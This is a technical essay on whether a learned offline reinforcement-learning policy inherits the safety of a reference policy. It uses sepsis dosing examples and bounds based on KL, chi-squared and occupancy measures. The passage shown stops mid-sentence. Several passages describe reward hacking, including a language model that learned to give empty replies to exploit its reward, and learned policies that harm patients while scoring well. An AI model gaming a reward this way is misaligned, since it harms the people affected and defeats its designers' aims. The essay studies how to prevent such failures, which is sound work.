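# Does a safe reference policy make the learned offline policy safe?

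## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a series of decisions that maximises a numerical reward. Usually the algorithm tries actions and observes the results. In offline reinforcement learning, or offline learning for short, it cannot try actions and must produce a decision rule from a fixed set of records of past decisions. Medicine is a natural application. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that letting a half-trained rule treat patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals hold large archives of what doctors did and what happened next.

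The new rule does not in general inherit the old one's safety. The records usually come from people or systems that already do the job acceptably, and many methods penalise the new rule for departing from the old one, but inferring safety from these facts requires further assumptions. Several of those assumptions can fail without any sign in the records.

### A dosing problem

The running example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In intensive care, doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, turned the records of 19,275 sepsis patients into a learning problem. They summarised 47 features of each patient at four-hour intervals and sorted each of the two treatments into five levels, the lowest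 being none, which gives 25 possible combinations every four hours.

The patient's condition at one of these intervals is the state, $s$, and the chosen combination is the action, $a$. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. The patient then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$, which nobody knows exactly. Following a policy from admission to the end of the stay produces a trajectory, $\tau$, whose probability is a product:

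$$p_\pi(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of patients at admission. Changing the policy changes only the factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ and leaves the physiology in $T$ unchanged.

A reward scores each step. Gottesman and colleagues set it to zero until the last interval, then to a positive number if the patient survived and a negative one if not. The return, $J(\pi)$, is the expected sum of rewards under the policy, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ below one that shrinks later rewards. A cost, $c(s,a)$, scores harm in the same way. For instance, it could be 1 for every interval in which blood pressure is dangerously low. Its expected sum is $J_c(\pi)$.

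*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason for keeping two scores. Researchers often build the sepsis reward from a composite score of organ failure. A policy can do well on that score overall and still take patients through physiological states that no doctor would accept.

The last of the basic terms is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. Over $H$ steps without discounting,

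$$d^\pi(s,a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),\qquad J_c(\pi)=H\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

and the same identity holds for the return. Expected harm therefore depends on a policy only through where the policy goes. A change of action in one state also shifts the visits to later states. Suppose a new policy withholds vasopressors in the first four hours and copies the doctors exactly from then on. More patients will be in shock at the second interval, so the doctors' doses for shock, which may rest on a handful of recorded cases, now decide the fate of many.

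### Reference policy and behaviour policy

The argument involves two existing policies. The reference policy is the one the designers take to be safe, and they compare the learned policy with it or keep the learned policy close to it. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the records.

The behaviour policy and the reference policy sometimes coincide. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019), a known baseline policy collects the data and the algorithm then tries to improve on that baseline. The two seldom coincide in hospitals. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a dataset on insulin dosing in intensive care, describes its behaviour policy as unknown and complex, and the reference in such a ward might be a written protocol that staff follow most of the time. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) allows a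 reference that designers inherit from an earlier deployment or fit to actions known to be safe.

When the two policies differ, a safe reference policy guarantees nothing about the records, which may barely cover the situations the protocol would put patients in. A very safe behaviour policy leaves poor evidence about harm. Doctors who never give a lethal dose leave no record of its effects, so records from careless doctors would be more informative about harm.

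### Four meanings of "safe"

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term". Four of its meanings matter for the question here.

- The learned policy's return is no lower than the reference's, up to a margin $\zeta$: $J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\zeta$. Researchers call a high-probability guarantee of this kind safe policy improvement.
- The expected cost stays under a limit: $J_c(\pi)\le\ell$.
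- The policy never reaches a harmful state: $\Pr(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t)=0$, where $U$ is the set of harmful states.
- A rare catastrophe stays below a stated probability: $\Pr(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t)\le p$.

A policy guaranteed to be safe in one of these senses may not be safe in another. The return guarantee is the easiest to misread, because "safe" in its name refers to performance. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that it ensures only approximate improvement over a policy assumed to be safe, and does not bound the safety of the new policy. For example, a dosing policy could save more patients but cause dangerous falls in blood pressure in more of the survivors, which would raise both the return and the cost. Accordingly, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, a simulated benchmark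 for treatment policies, report effectiveness and safety separately, using the organ-failure score for the first and blood lactate level for the second.

Two policies can have the same expected cost but different probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose a patient's stay lasts twenty intervals, each interval in shock has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 1 per patient. One policy puts 5% of patients into shock for all twenty intervals, and another puts 50% into shock for two intervals each. Both have an expected cost of 1 and meet the limit, but a patient is ten times as likely to go into shock under the second.

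In one special case a cost limit does cap the probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t)\;\le\;\sum_t\Pr(s_t\in U)\;=\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}(s_t\in U)\Big]$$

If the cost counts visits to harmful states without discounting, a limit of 0.02 on the expected count keeps the probability of any visit at or below 2%. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$, shock at the twentieth interval counts as only 0.38, so a policy that delays the harm can meet the limit even when the probability of harm exceeds 2%. Meeting the limit on probability also doesn't guarantee meeting the limit on the expected count. If 1% of patients spend twenty intervals in shock, the probability is 1% but the expected count is 0.2, ten times the limit. A well-chosen cost can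 therefore imply the limit on probability, but the two conditions are not equivalent. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion for robots that must avoid collisions.

Never reaching a harmful state is the strictest of the four about harm. It implies every limit on the probability of reaching one, and every limit on cost if only harmful states carry a cost. But it implies nothing about return. For example, a policy that keeps every patient out of shock by heavy early dosing might shorten lives in ways that the set $U$ doesn't cover.

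Guarantees from data involve a second probability, $\delta$, which is easy to confuse with $p$. The records are a random sample, and an unlucky sample can mislead any algorithm, so a theorem typically holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of the records. Galesloot and colleagues use both probabilities in their experiments. On three of their four test problems, the method permits an action if its worst-case chance of breaking the safety requirement is under 20%, assuming the safest choices afterwards. That worst-case chance is calculated with 90% confidence. A smaller $\delta$ would raise the confidence without lowering the 20% limit.

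### Three doses

The simplest failure involves one decision, which of three doses of a drug to give to one kind of patient. Dose A is one unit, B is two and C is five. The reference policy gives A to 90% of patients and B to 10%, and never gives C. It also produced the records, so the reference and behaviour policies are the same, which is the most favourable arrangement. At most 2% of patients may suffer serious harm.

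| Dose | Reference's probability | True recovery | Recovery in the fitted model | True serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 unit) | 90% | 70% | 70% | 1% |
| B (2 units) | 10% | 75% | 75% | 6% |
| C (5 units) | 0% | 30% | 90% | 40% |

Under the reference, 70.5% of patients recover (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 75) and 1.5% suffer serious harm (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6), which is within the limit. The algorithm fits a straight line to the recorded recovery rates for A and B, then chooses the dose with the highest estimated recovery. The line rises five percentage points per unit and predicts 90% recovery at five units, so the learned policy gives everyone C. But five units are toxic. Recovery falls to 30% and serious harm rises to 40%, so the policy fails on return, expected cost and the probability of catastrophe. If A and B caused no serious harm, it would also fail in the remaining sense, because the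 reference would never harm anyone and the learned policy would still harm 40% of patients.

More records of the same sort would not help. A million of them would estimate the effects of A and B to within a fraction of a percent but include no patient on dose C. The reference policy would produce the same distribution of records in a second world where C cures 90% of patients and harms nobody, so an algorithm that chooses C in that good world chooses it equally often in the bad one. Any guarantee has to come from outside the records, either from knowledge about C or from a rule against choosing it, which would lose cures in the good world.

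The model erred upwards partly by chance and partly because choosing the maximum favours upward errors. If all 25 combinations in the sepsis problem were equally good, and each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate would exceed the truth by about 0.2 on average. An algorithm that can experiment gives the overrated action to a few patients and lowers its estimate based on the results. An offline algorithm can't do this, so, as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains, its error persists and spreads to the estimated values of earlier decisions that lead towards the overrated action.

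Gottesman and colleagues found a case close to dose C in real sepsis records. The standard algorithm they ran tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records contained many poor outcomes for aggressive treatment and almost no examples of minimal treatment. The algorithm therefore rated minimal treatment higher. In a separate test, the model estimated a learned policy's value at up to 70, on a scale where the doctors' results score about 30 and zero mortality scores about 50. Learned policies can also err towards too much treatment. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) found that a learned sepsis policy tended to recommend high doses of vasopressor, which they thought small samples might explain.

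A policy's estimated value can depend heavily on the assumed effects of treatments that are rare or missing in the records. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, changed only how ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulator built from clinical records, handles treatments that doctors rarely gave. A policy that doses at random has a value of 0.78 if those treatments are assumed to have the average effect of the well-recorded ones, and 0.01 if they are assumed to lead straight to death. Only 6.6% of the policy comparisons that involve such treatments have the same result under every assumption about the missing effects.

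Forbidding C does not make the learned policy safe. Without C, the algorithm gives B to everyone, and this time its estimates are correct. Recovery rises to 75%, so the policy has a higher return than the reference, but serious harm rises to 6%, three times the limit. The reference was safe with B because it used B sparingly. The algorithm optimizes only for recovery, so nothing in its objective limits how often it gives B.

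### What a guarantee could rest on

Safety can carry over from the reference to the learned policy if enough of the following hold.

1. The learned policy stays so close to the reference that the extra harm has a known ceiling.
2. The records cover the states and actions that the learned policy would visit.
3. The algorithm is cautious about gaps in the records, either giving low value to whatever they leave uncertain or keeping the reference's own choices there.
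4. Training enforces an explicit limit on a cost that measures the relevant harm, and the records suffice to estimate that cost.
5. The reward that training maximises tracks what the designers want, unlike the one in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke patients in which the severity of the illness leaked into the reward and flattered the learned policy.
6. The reference in the training procedure is the safe policy itself and not an approximate copy, since even a policy fitted only to safe records can, as *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) warns, stray outside them when it runs.
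7. The reference stays in use after training, so that it can restrain the learned policy or take over from it.

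## How far staying close to the reference limits harm

If the learned policy stays close enough to a safe reference, the extra harm it can do is limited. How limited depends heavily on how designers measure closeness. Suppose a catastrophe has a one in a million chance of happening under the reference. Two distance limits that look similar could allow very different probabilities under the learned policy: no more than one in ten thousand with one, and no more than two in five with the other.

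### Four measures of distance and one harmful event

Let $E$ be a harmful event at any point in a patient's stay, such as going into shock. It has probability $p$ under the reference and $q$ under the learned policy, and the problem is to find the largest possible $q$. The density ratio, $w$, is the number of times likelier a trajectory is under the learned policy than under the reference:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

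The patient's physiology, $T$, and the distribution of patients at admission are in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so they cancel. Designers can therefore compute the ratio from the two policies alone. This is a large part of the appeal of staying close to the reference in offline learning, where nobody knows $T$.

If the ratio never exceeds $C$, each harmful trajectory is at most $C$ times as likely under the learned policy as under the reference policy, so summing over the harmful trajectories gives $q\le Cp$.

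The total variation distance between the two policies is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any single event. If it is at most $e$, then $q\le p+e$ by definition.

The chi-squared divergence, $D$, is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into a ceiling:

$$q-p=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)\,\mathbb{1}_E\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\mathbb{1}_E\big]}=\sqrt{Dp}$$

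The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\ln w$ under the learned policy, in units called nats. It is the usual choice for a penalty in training. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive its ceiling in two steps. They first discard everything about the trajectory except whether $E$ happened. Discarding information can't increase a divergence, so a KL of $k$ nats between the policies allows at most $k$ nats between two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$:

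$$k\;\ge\;q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\ge\;q\ln\frac1p-\ln 2$$

The last step holds because $q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ is never below $-\ln 2$. Rearranging gives $q\le(k+\ln 2)/\ln(1/p)$.

| Limit on distance | Ceiling on $q$ | $p$ = one in a million | $p$ = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of 100 | $Cp$ | 0.0001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Chi-squared of 100 | $p+\sqrt{pD}$ | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
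| KL of 5 nats | $(k+\ln 2)/\ln(1/p)$ | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Total variation of 0.01 | $p+e$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

KL limits harm poorly because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 0.41 takes a density ratio of about 410,000, but the logarithm of that is only 12.9. The log ratio is therefore 12.9 nats on 41% of occasions and about minus half a nat on the rest, which averages to about 5 nats. The ceiling is nearly exact, since solving the coin inequality directly gives 0.411.

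Ordinary optimisation can also produce this worst case. For a single decision, the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL is the reference reweighted by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. If the training reward for the catastrophic action is $13.5\beta$ higher than for every other action, the best policy under the penalty chooses it 41% of the time. Keeping that probability below one in ten thousand, as the ratio cap of 100 does, would require a KL limit of about 0.0004 nats.

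### Events the reference never produces

When $p$ is zero, a finite limit on the density ratio, the chi-squared divergence or the KL keeps $q$ at zero. Dose C in the earlier example illustrates this. The reference never gave it, so any policy that does so is infinitely far away on all three measures, and any of the three limits would have prevented the disaster. (The KL has to average under the learned policy. If it averages under the reference instead, 5 nats allow an event that the reference never produces to have a probability of 99%.)

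Total variation gives no such protection, because an optimiser will use any permitted deviation to pursue its objective, even if the result is harmful. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a policy that maximises some objective within a fixed total variation distance of the reference. They prove that every action the policy takes more often than the reference does is optimal for that objective. If an action that is not optimal had gained probability, moving a little of that gain to a sequence of optimal actions would raise the objective. The distance would not rise, because the removal reduces it by as much as the addition can increase it. So the original policy could not have been the maximiser.

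The theorem holds even if the reference is perfect, because it concerns only what the optimiser adds. Suppose the designers of the dosing policy allow a total variation of 0.05 from the reference. The fitted model rates dose C highest and dose A lowest, so the optimiser moves 5% of patients from A to C. The model predicts that recovery will rise from 70.5% to 71.5%. Recovery actually falls to 68.5%, and serious harm rises from 1.5% to 3.45%, which exceeds the 2% limit.

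Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to total variation for safety because, if a learned policy's KL from the safe policy is finite, any outcome that is impossible under the safe policy is also impossible under the learned one. This argument works only if KL is measured from the safe policy itself, since a policy can be close to an imitation of the safe policy and still have infinite KL from the original.

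### What a ceiling costs and what it needs

A cap on the density ratio can also limit how often the learned policy gives dose B. Since the reference causes serious harm in 1.5% of patients, a cap of 4/3 keeps the learned policy within the 2% limit. Under this cap, the policy can give B to 13.3% of patients. If the designers knew the true effects of each dose, they could let the policy give B to 20% and still meet the limit. The cap is stricter than necessary because it keeps harm within the limit however that harm is spread over the doses, even if B causes all of it. Designers can also calibrate the cap on data, which may allow a looser one.

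Every ceiling depends on $p$, which is hard to estimate for rare events. If none of the 19,275 patients in the sepsis records had suffered a particular catastrophe, and we treated the patients as independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability under the doctors' policy is below about 1.6 in 10,000. With $p$ at that upper bound, a ratio cap of 100 gives a ceiling of 1.6%, a chi-squared limit of 100 gives 12.5%, and a KL limit of 5 nats gives 65%.

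The ceilings also apply to expected cost, because Gerchinovitz and colleagues extend their argument from events to any quantity between 0 and 1. Dividing the total cost of a stay by its maximum gives such a quantity, and its expected values then replace $p$ and $q$.

### From one decision to a whole stay

Training procedures often limit the learned policy's distance from the reference at each decision, but small distances add up over a long sequence of decisions because density ratios multiply. A cap of 1.1 on the ratio at each decision allows a ratio of $1.1^{100}\approx 13{,}800$ over 100 decisions, which could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1.4%.

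Suppose a patient suffers fluid overload only after receiving fluids at every one of 100 intervals, and the reference policy gives fluids with probability 87.1% at each interval. The chance of overload is then one in a million. A learned policy that gives fluids with probability 95.8%, a tenth more often, raises that chance to 1.4%. This is an increase of about 14,000 times, the most that 100 decisions allow when the ratio of the learned policy's probability to the reference's is capped at 1.1 for each decision. To limit the increase over the whole stay to 100 times, the cap on each decision would have to be about 1.047.

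Chi-squared divergence compounds in a similar way, so 0.05 per decision can reach about 130 after 100 decisions. KL only adds, so the KL for the whole course is the expected sum of the KLs at the states the learned policy visits. An average of 0.05 nats over 100 decisions totals 5 nats, for which the ceiling in the table is 0.41.

An average per decision also doesn't show when the policy departs from the reference. The policy can copy the reference for 99 decisions and use all 5 nats on the last. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model on a reward it could exploit by giving empty replies, limiting the total KL to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They then doubled the length of the conversations, which halved the average KL per token (a word or a piece of one). Empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat limit and became more frequent with the 20-nat limit. Cohen and colleagues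 advise practitioners to think in terms of the total KL.

A total variation of 0.01 per decision adds up to 1 after 100 decisions, and a ceiling of $p+1$ guarantees nothing. We can get a slightly better bound if the two policies differ by at most 0.01 in every state. We can then match their random choices so that they agree on each decision with probability at least 0.99. They agree on all 100 with probability at least $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$, so the probability of harm rises by at most about 0.63. A policy reaches that figure if it takes a fatal action 1% of the time at each step while the reference never takes it.

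### Where the extra harm comes from

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, gives an exact account of how these small departures add up. Write $A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ for the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$. This is the return expected from taking $a$ once and then following the reference, minus the return expected from following the reference all along. The lemma is

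$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

To see why, let $V(s)$ be the reference's expected return from state $s$ onwards. On average, each advantage equals the reward at that step plus $V$ of the next state minus $V$ of the current state. In the sum, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the total reward under the learned policy minus the reference's expected return from the start. The same identity holds with costs in place of rewards.

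The average is over the states that the learned policy visits. The reference may rarely reach some of these states, so an algorithm with only the reference's records must approximate it. A common approximation averages the same advantages over the recorded states instead. If the policies differ by total variation $\varepsilon$ at each decision, then by decision $t$ their distributions over states can differ by $(t-1)\varepsilon$. The advantages contribute another factor of $\varepsilon$, so the error over $H$ decisions can grow as $\varepsilon^2H^2$. For an outcome between 0 and 1, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=100$, the bound on the error is 0.99.

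The same problem arises in language models, where one answer can run to thousands of tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version of the lemma for finite sequences and a bound in which the length of the answer replaces the usual $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the classical bounds grow with the square of the length, and derives others that grow with its 3/2 power or linearly. These bounds all depend on the largest divergence at any single token, so Trust Region Masking drops entire sequences from training if they exceed the divergence limit.

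It also matters when the policy departs from the reference. If each interval can add up to 1 unit of harm, a different dose at the first of 100 intervals can affect all 100, while a different dose at the last can affect only one. The same small change in probabilities can therefore do 100 times as much damage at the start as at the end. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about text and proposes a limit that depends on position, together with a limit on the total departure over the tokens so far.

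### Close actions and close visits

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car on a coastal road beside a cliff. The safe policy drives slowly and stays on the road. The training reward favours arriving quickly and doesn't require the car to stay on the road. A slightly higher probability of a sharp turn towards the edge barely changes the distribution of actions but can send the car over the cliff.

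Suppose the car makes one decision a second for 100 seconds. The safe policy turns towards the edge with probability one in a hundred million each second, and the learned policy does so with probability 1%. At each decision the policies differ by 0.01 in total variation and about 0.13 nats in KL. Yet the learned policy goes over the cliff on 63% of trips, while the safe policy does so on one in a million. The occupancy measures differ far more than the actions, because the car spends an average of 37 of the 100 seconds at the bottom of the cliff under the learned policy.

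Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, however small the KL allowed per step, there is a problem in which a policy within that limit loses almost all of the possible return. Their proof uses a waiting state, where the reward is zero, and a working state, where the reward is almost full forever. The policy moves from the first to the second by taking a particular action. Suppose the safe policy takes that action about 1% of the time, so it waits about 100 steps, and the learned policy never takes it. The KL between them is 0.01 nats per step. With a discount factor that gives weight to roughly the next 2,000 steps, the safe policy earns over 90% of the maximum return and the learned policy earns nothing.

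This result is consistent with the KL ceiling. The discounted sum of the KL over the whole course is about 20 nats, and at that total the ceiling no longer rules out the failure.

The construction also has one action in the working state that gives slightly more reward than the other, and the safe policy almost never takes it. The best policy always takes it, so its KL from the safe policy is large, and the construction can make this KL arbitrarily large. In such a problem, any KL limit loose enough to allow the best policy also allows the policy that gets no reward.

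Closeness of occupancy measures avoids this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $J$ is the average reward per step, then

$$\big|J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\big|d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big|$$

The proof takes one line, because the return is a sum of rewards weighted by visits. The inequality holds for every cost and every reward function, including the true one, which nobody has been able to specify. It still holds with half the right-hand side, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any two policies some reward function makes the difference at least that large. A similar bound exists for closeness of actions, but it has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma=0.99$, the limit on actions must be 100 times tighter to give the same guarantee.

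If the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state, the KL between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KLs between action distributions. Text generation meets both conditions because the state is the text so far.

### Tests in simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of closeness in simulators of motorway traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns. Each training reward left out something important. For insulin, it counted the cost of treatment, while the true reward measured the risk to the patient's health. They trained policies with a penalty on distance from the reference policy, measured in either actions or visits, and took the median of five runs.

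The insulin results were the most mixed. The safe policy had a true reward of −72,600, and training without a penalty gave −599,000. When the penalty's strength was tuned on the true reward, the penalty on actions gave −73,400, no better than the safe policy, and the penalty on visits to states and actions gave −48,900. But designers who knew the true reward would not need a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried a rule that does not use the true reward and picks the strength at which the measured distance falls most sharply. This gave −459,900 for actions and −181,700 for visits, so even the better penalty left the patient worse off than the safe policy did. In traffic and the pandemic, under the same rule, the penalty on visits gave a higher true reward than the safe policy, and the penalty on actions gave a much lower one.

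Distance between visits was also a better warning sign than distance between actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well each distance identified the stretches of training in which the training reward was higher than the safe policy's but the true reward was lower. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance between visits scored 0.99 for insulin and 0.94 for the pandemic, while the distance between actions scored 0.79 and 0.82.

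The distance between visits is harder to measure in offline learning. The researchers measured it by running both policies in the simulator and training a neural network to tell their states and actions apart. An offline algorithm has to estimate those visits from the records, which it doesn't need to do to measure the distance between actions.

The other limitation is that keeping the two policies' occupancy measures close bounds the expected cost, which can stay low even when a catastrophe is likely. If the reference never puts a patient into shock and the learned policy puts every patient into shock for one interval out of 100, their occupancy measures can still be within 0.01 of each other in total variation. A later version of the paper uses chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures in a theorem about training rewards that correlate with the true reward.

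### A reference that moves

These upper bounds all assume a fixed reference. Many training procedures instead limit how far each updated policy can be from the previous one, so the reference moves with the learned policy.

*Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adapting robots to new tasks, gives a simple example of how small updates can add up to a large change in the policy. The policy is a normal distribution with unit variance, initially centred on zero, and each update moves its centre by the same vector $v$. Each update produces a policy with a KL of $\lVert v\rVert^2/2$ from the previous one, but after $K$ updates the KL from the original policy is $K^2\lVert v\rVert^2/2$. If $v$ has length 0.1, each update has a KL of only 0.005 nats, and 100 of them sum to 0.5 nats, but the final policy is 50 nats from the original. A value more than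 five standard deviations from zero in the direction of $v$ had a probability of about three in ten million under the original policy and is almost certain under the final one.

Ratio caps fail in the same way. Even if a strict cap prevents each update from multiplying an action's probability by more than 1.2, an action that starts with a probability of one in a million can reach 87% after 75 updates.

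*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an objective, shared by many methods for training language models, that penalizes departure from a fixed reference. Some recipes, such as DAPO, set that penalty to zero and restrict only the ratio to the policy before the update. Zhu and colleagues show that small updates of this kind still have a small KL each, and they found that the KL remained bounded during a DAPO run. Drift is therefore not inevitable, but limiting each update doesn't rule it out.

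Even when each update uses the previous policy as its reference, the final policy earns at least as much return as the original, provided no update lowers the return. Harm can still accumulate, because each update can raise the return while adding a little harm, and the next update starts from the more harmful policy. Keeping every updated policy within a fixed distance of the original would again put an upper limit on harm.

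Lu and colleagues also tested a method that leaves a pretrained robot model unchanged and learns what random noise to feed it. One variant included a term that rewards variety in the noise but does not keep the average noise near its original value of zero. While a real robot was learning to place beads with this variant, some of the noise approached the permitted limit of five standard deviations, and the robot made unintended contact with the table. A single experiment can't show that the noise's drift from zero caused the contact. Lu and colleagues add that even a bound on the noise would not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions without further assumptions about the model, the controller and the surroundings.

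## What the reference's data must cover

The ceilings in the previous section assume that the learned policy turns every permitted departure from the reference into harm. A direct estimate of the learned policy's harm could be much tighter, but in offline learning it has to come from the records, and it is unreliable wherever the policy takes actions that are rare in the records.

### Coverage as a number

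Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the records that have state $s$ and action $a$. The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, which Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define as the largest ratio between a policy's visits and the records:

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

In the three-dose example, a policy that gives everyone B has a coefficient of 10, because B makes up 10% of the records. A policy that gives everyone C has an infinite coefficient. If the reference produced the records, its coefficient is 1.

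In that case, capping the density ratio of whole trajectories at 100 also keeps $C^\pi$ at or below 100, since no state-action pair can become more than 100 times as frequent. The converse is false, because the trajectory ratio can compound to a very large value while the frequency of every state-action pair barely changes. Coverage is therefore a weaker requirement, but it is harder to check because $d^\pi$ depends on the unknown physiology $T$.

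Some guarantees need a small coefficient for only one policy, usually the best one, while others need it for every policy. In the dosing example, the all-policy coefficient is infinite because of C, even though the records cover B fairly well. Records that cover the best policy may not cover the learned one, so single-policy coverage helps only if something, such as pessimism, keeps the algorithm away from policies that the records don't cover.

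Wei, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the maximum with a squared average:

$$C_2^\pi=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\left(\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

The square of $C_2^\pi$ is one plus the chi-squared divergence between the learned policy's visits and the records. It is never larger than the maximum ratio, $C^\pi$, and can be far smaller. For example, if the learned policy gives a dose to 1% of patients and the dose appears in one of every 10,000 records, $C^\pi$ is 100 but $C_2^\pi$ is only 1.41. If the policy gives the dose to 0.1% of patients and it appears in one of every million records, $C^\pi$ rises to 1,000 and $C_2^\pi$ stays at 1.41.

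Both coefficients are based on visits, which can be stricter than necessary when a good model could predict the effects of doses between the recorded ones. *Robust* concentrability instead takes the worst case over the models that are plausible given the data. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), it never exceeds the ratio of visits if the true model is among the plausible ones. The same paper introduces a Bayesian version that averages over the models and is even less strict. Averaging is risky for rare catastrophes, because a model in which dose C is lethal gets little weight if the designers thought it unlikely from the start.

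### From error on the records to error in use

Suppose an algorithm estimates the cost of each action as $\hat c(s,a)$. Its average error under the learned policy is

$$\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,|\hat c-c|\;\le\;C^\pi\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,|\hat c-c|$$

The reference may have taken some action only once in 1,000 times. If the algorithm estimates that action's cost as 0 when the true cost is 1, and every other estimate is exact, the average error on the records is 0.001. A learned policy that always takes this action has a coefficient of 1,000 and an average error of 1. The model would have looked almost perfect in a test on held-out records.

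The squared-average coefficient gives a similar inequality, with the root-mean-square error in place of the average error. In this example the root-mean-square error on the records is 0.032 and $C_2^\pi$ is 31.6, so their product is again 1.

Over a long stay, the algorithm has to estimate the total cost still to come. Its one-step error is the gap between that estimate and the immediate cost plus the estimate for the next state. Summing these errors along a trajectory cancels the intermediate estimates, as in the performance difference lemma, so the error in the total is at most $H C^\pi$ times the average one-step error on the records. With $H = 20$ intervals, a coefficient $C^\pi = 10$ and an average one-step error of 0.001, the estimated total cost could be wrong by 0.2, which is too inaccurate to check a limit of 0.02.

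Coverage also determines how many records an algorithm needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues for problems with few enough states to list in a table. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best return, an algorithm needs on the order of $|\mathcal S|H^2C^*/\epsilon^2$ records, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $C^*$ is the best policy's coefficient. If $C^*$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy.

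*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) explains why the coefficient matters with two worlds, much like those in the example of dose C. If the worlds differ only in whether the policy's worst-covered state is good or bad, the algorithm can't tell them apart until that state appears in the records. If that state makes up one record in 2,000, it takes an average of 2,000 records to appear.

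### What a record without harm proves

Designers often call a reference "known to be safe" because it has a clean history. If its true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean history leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

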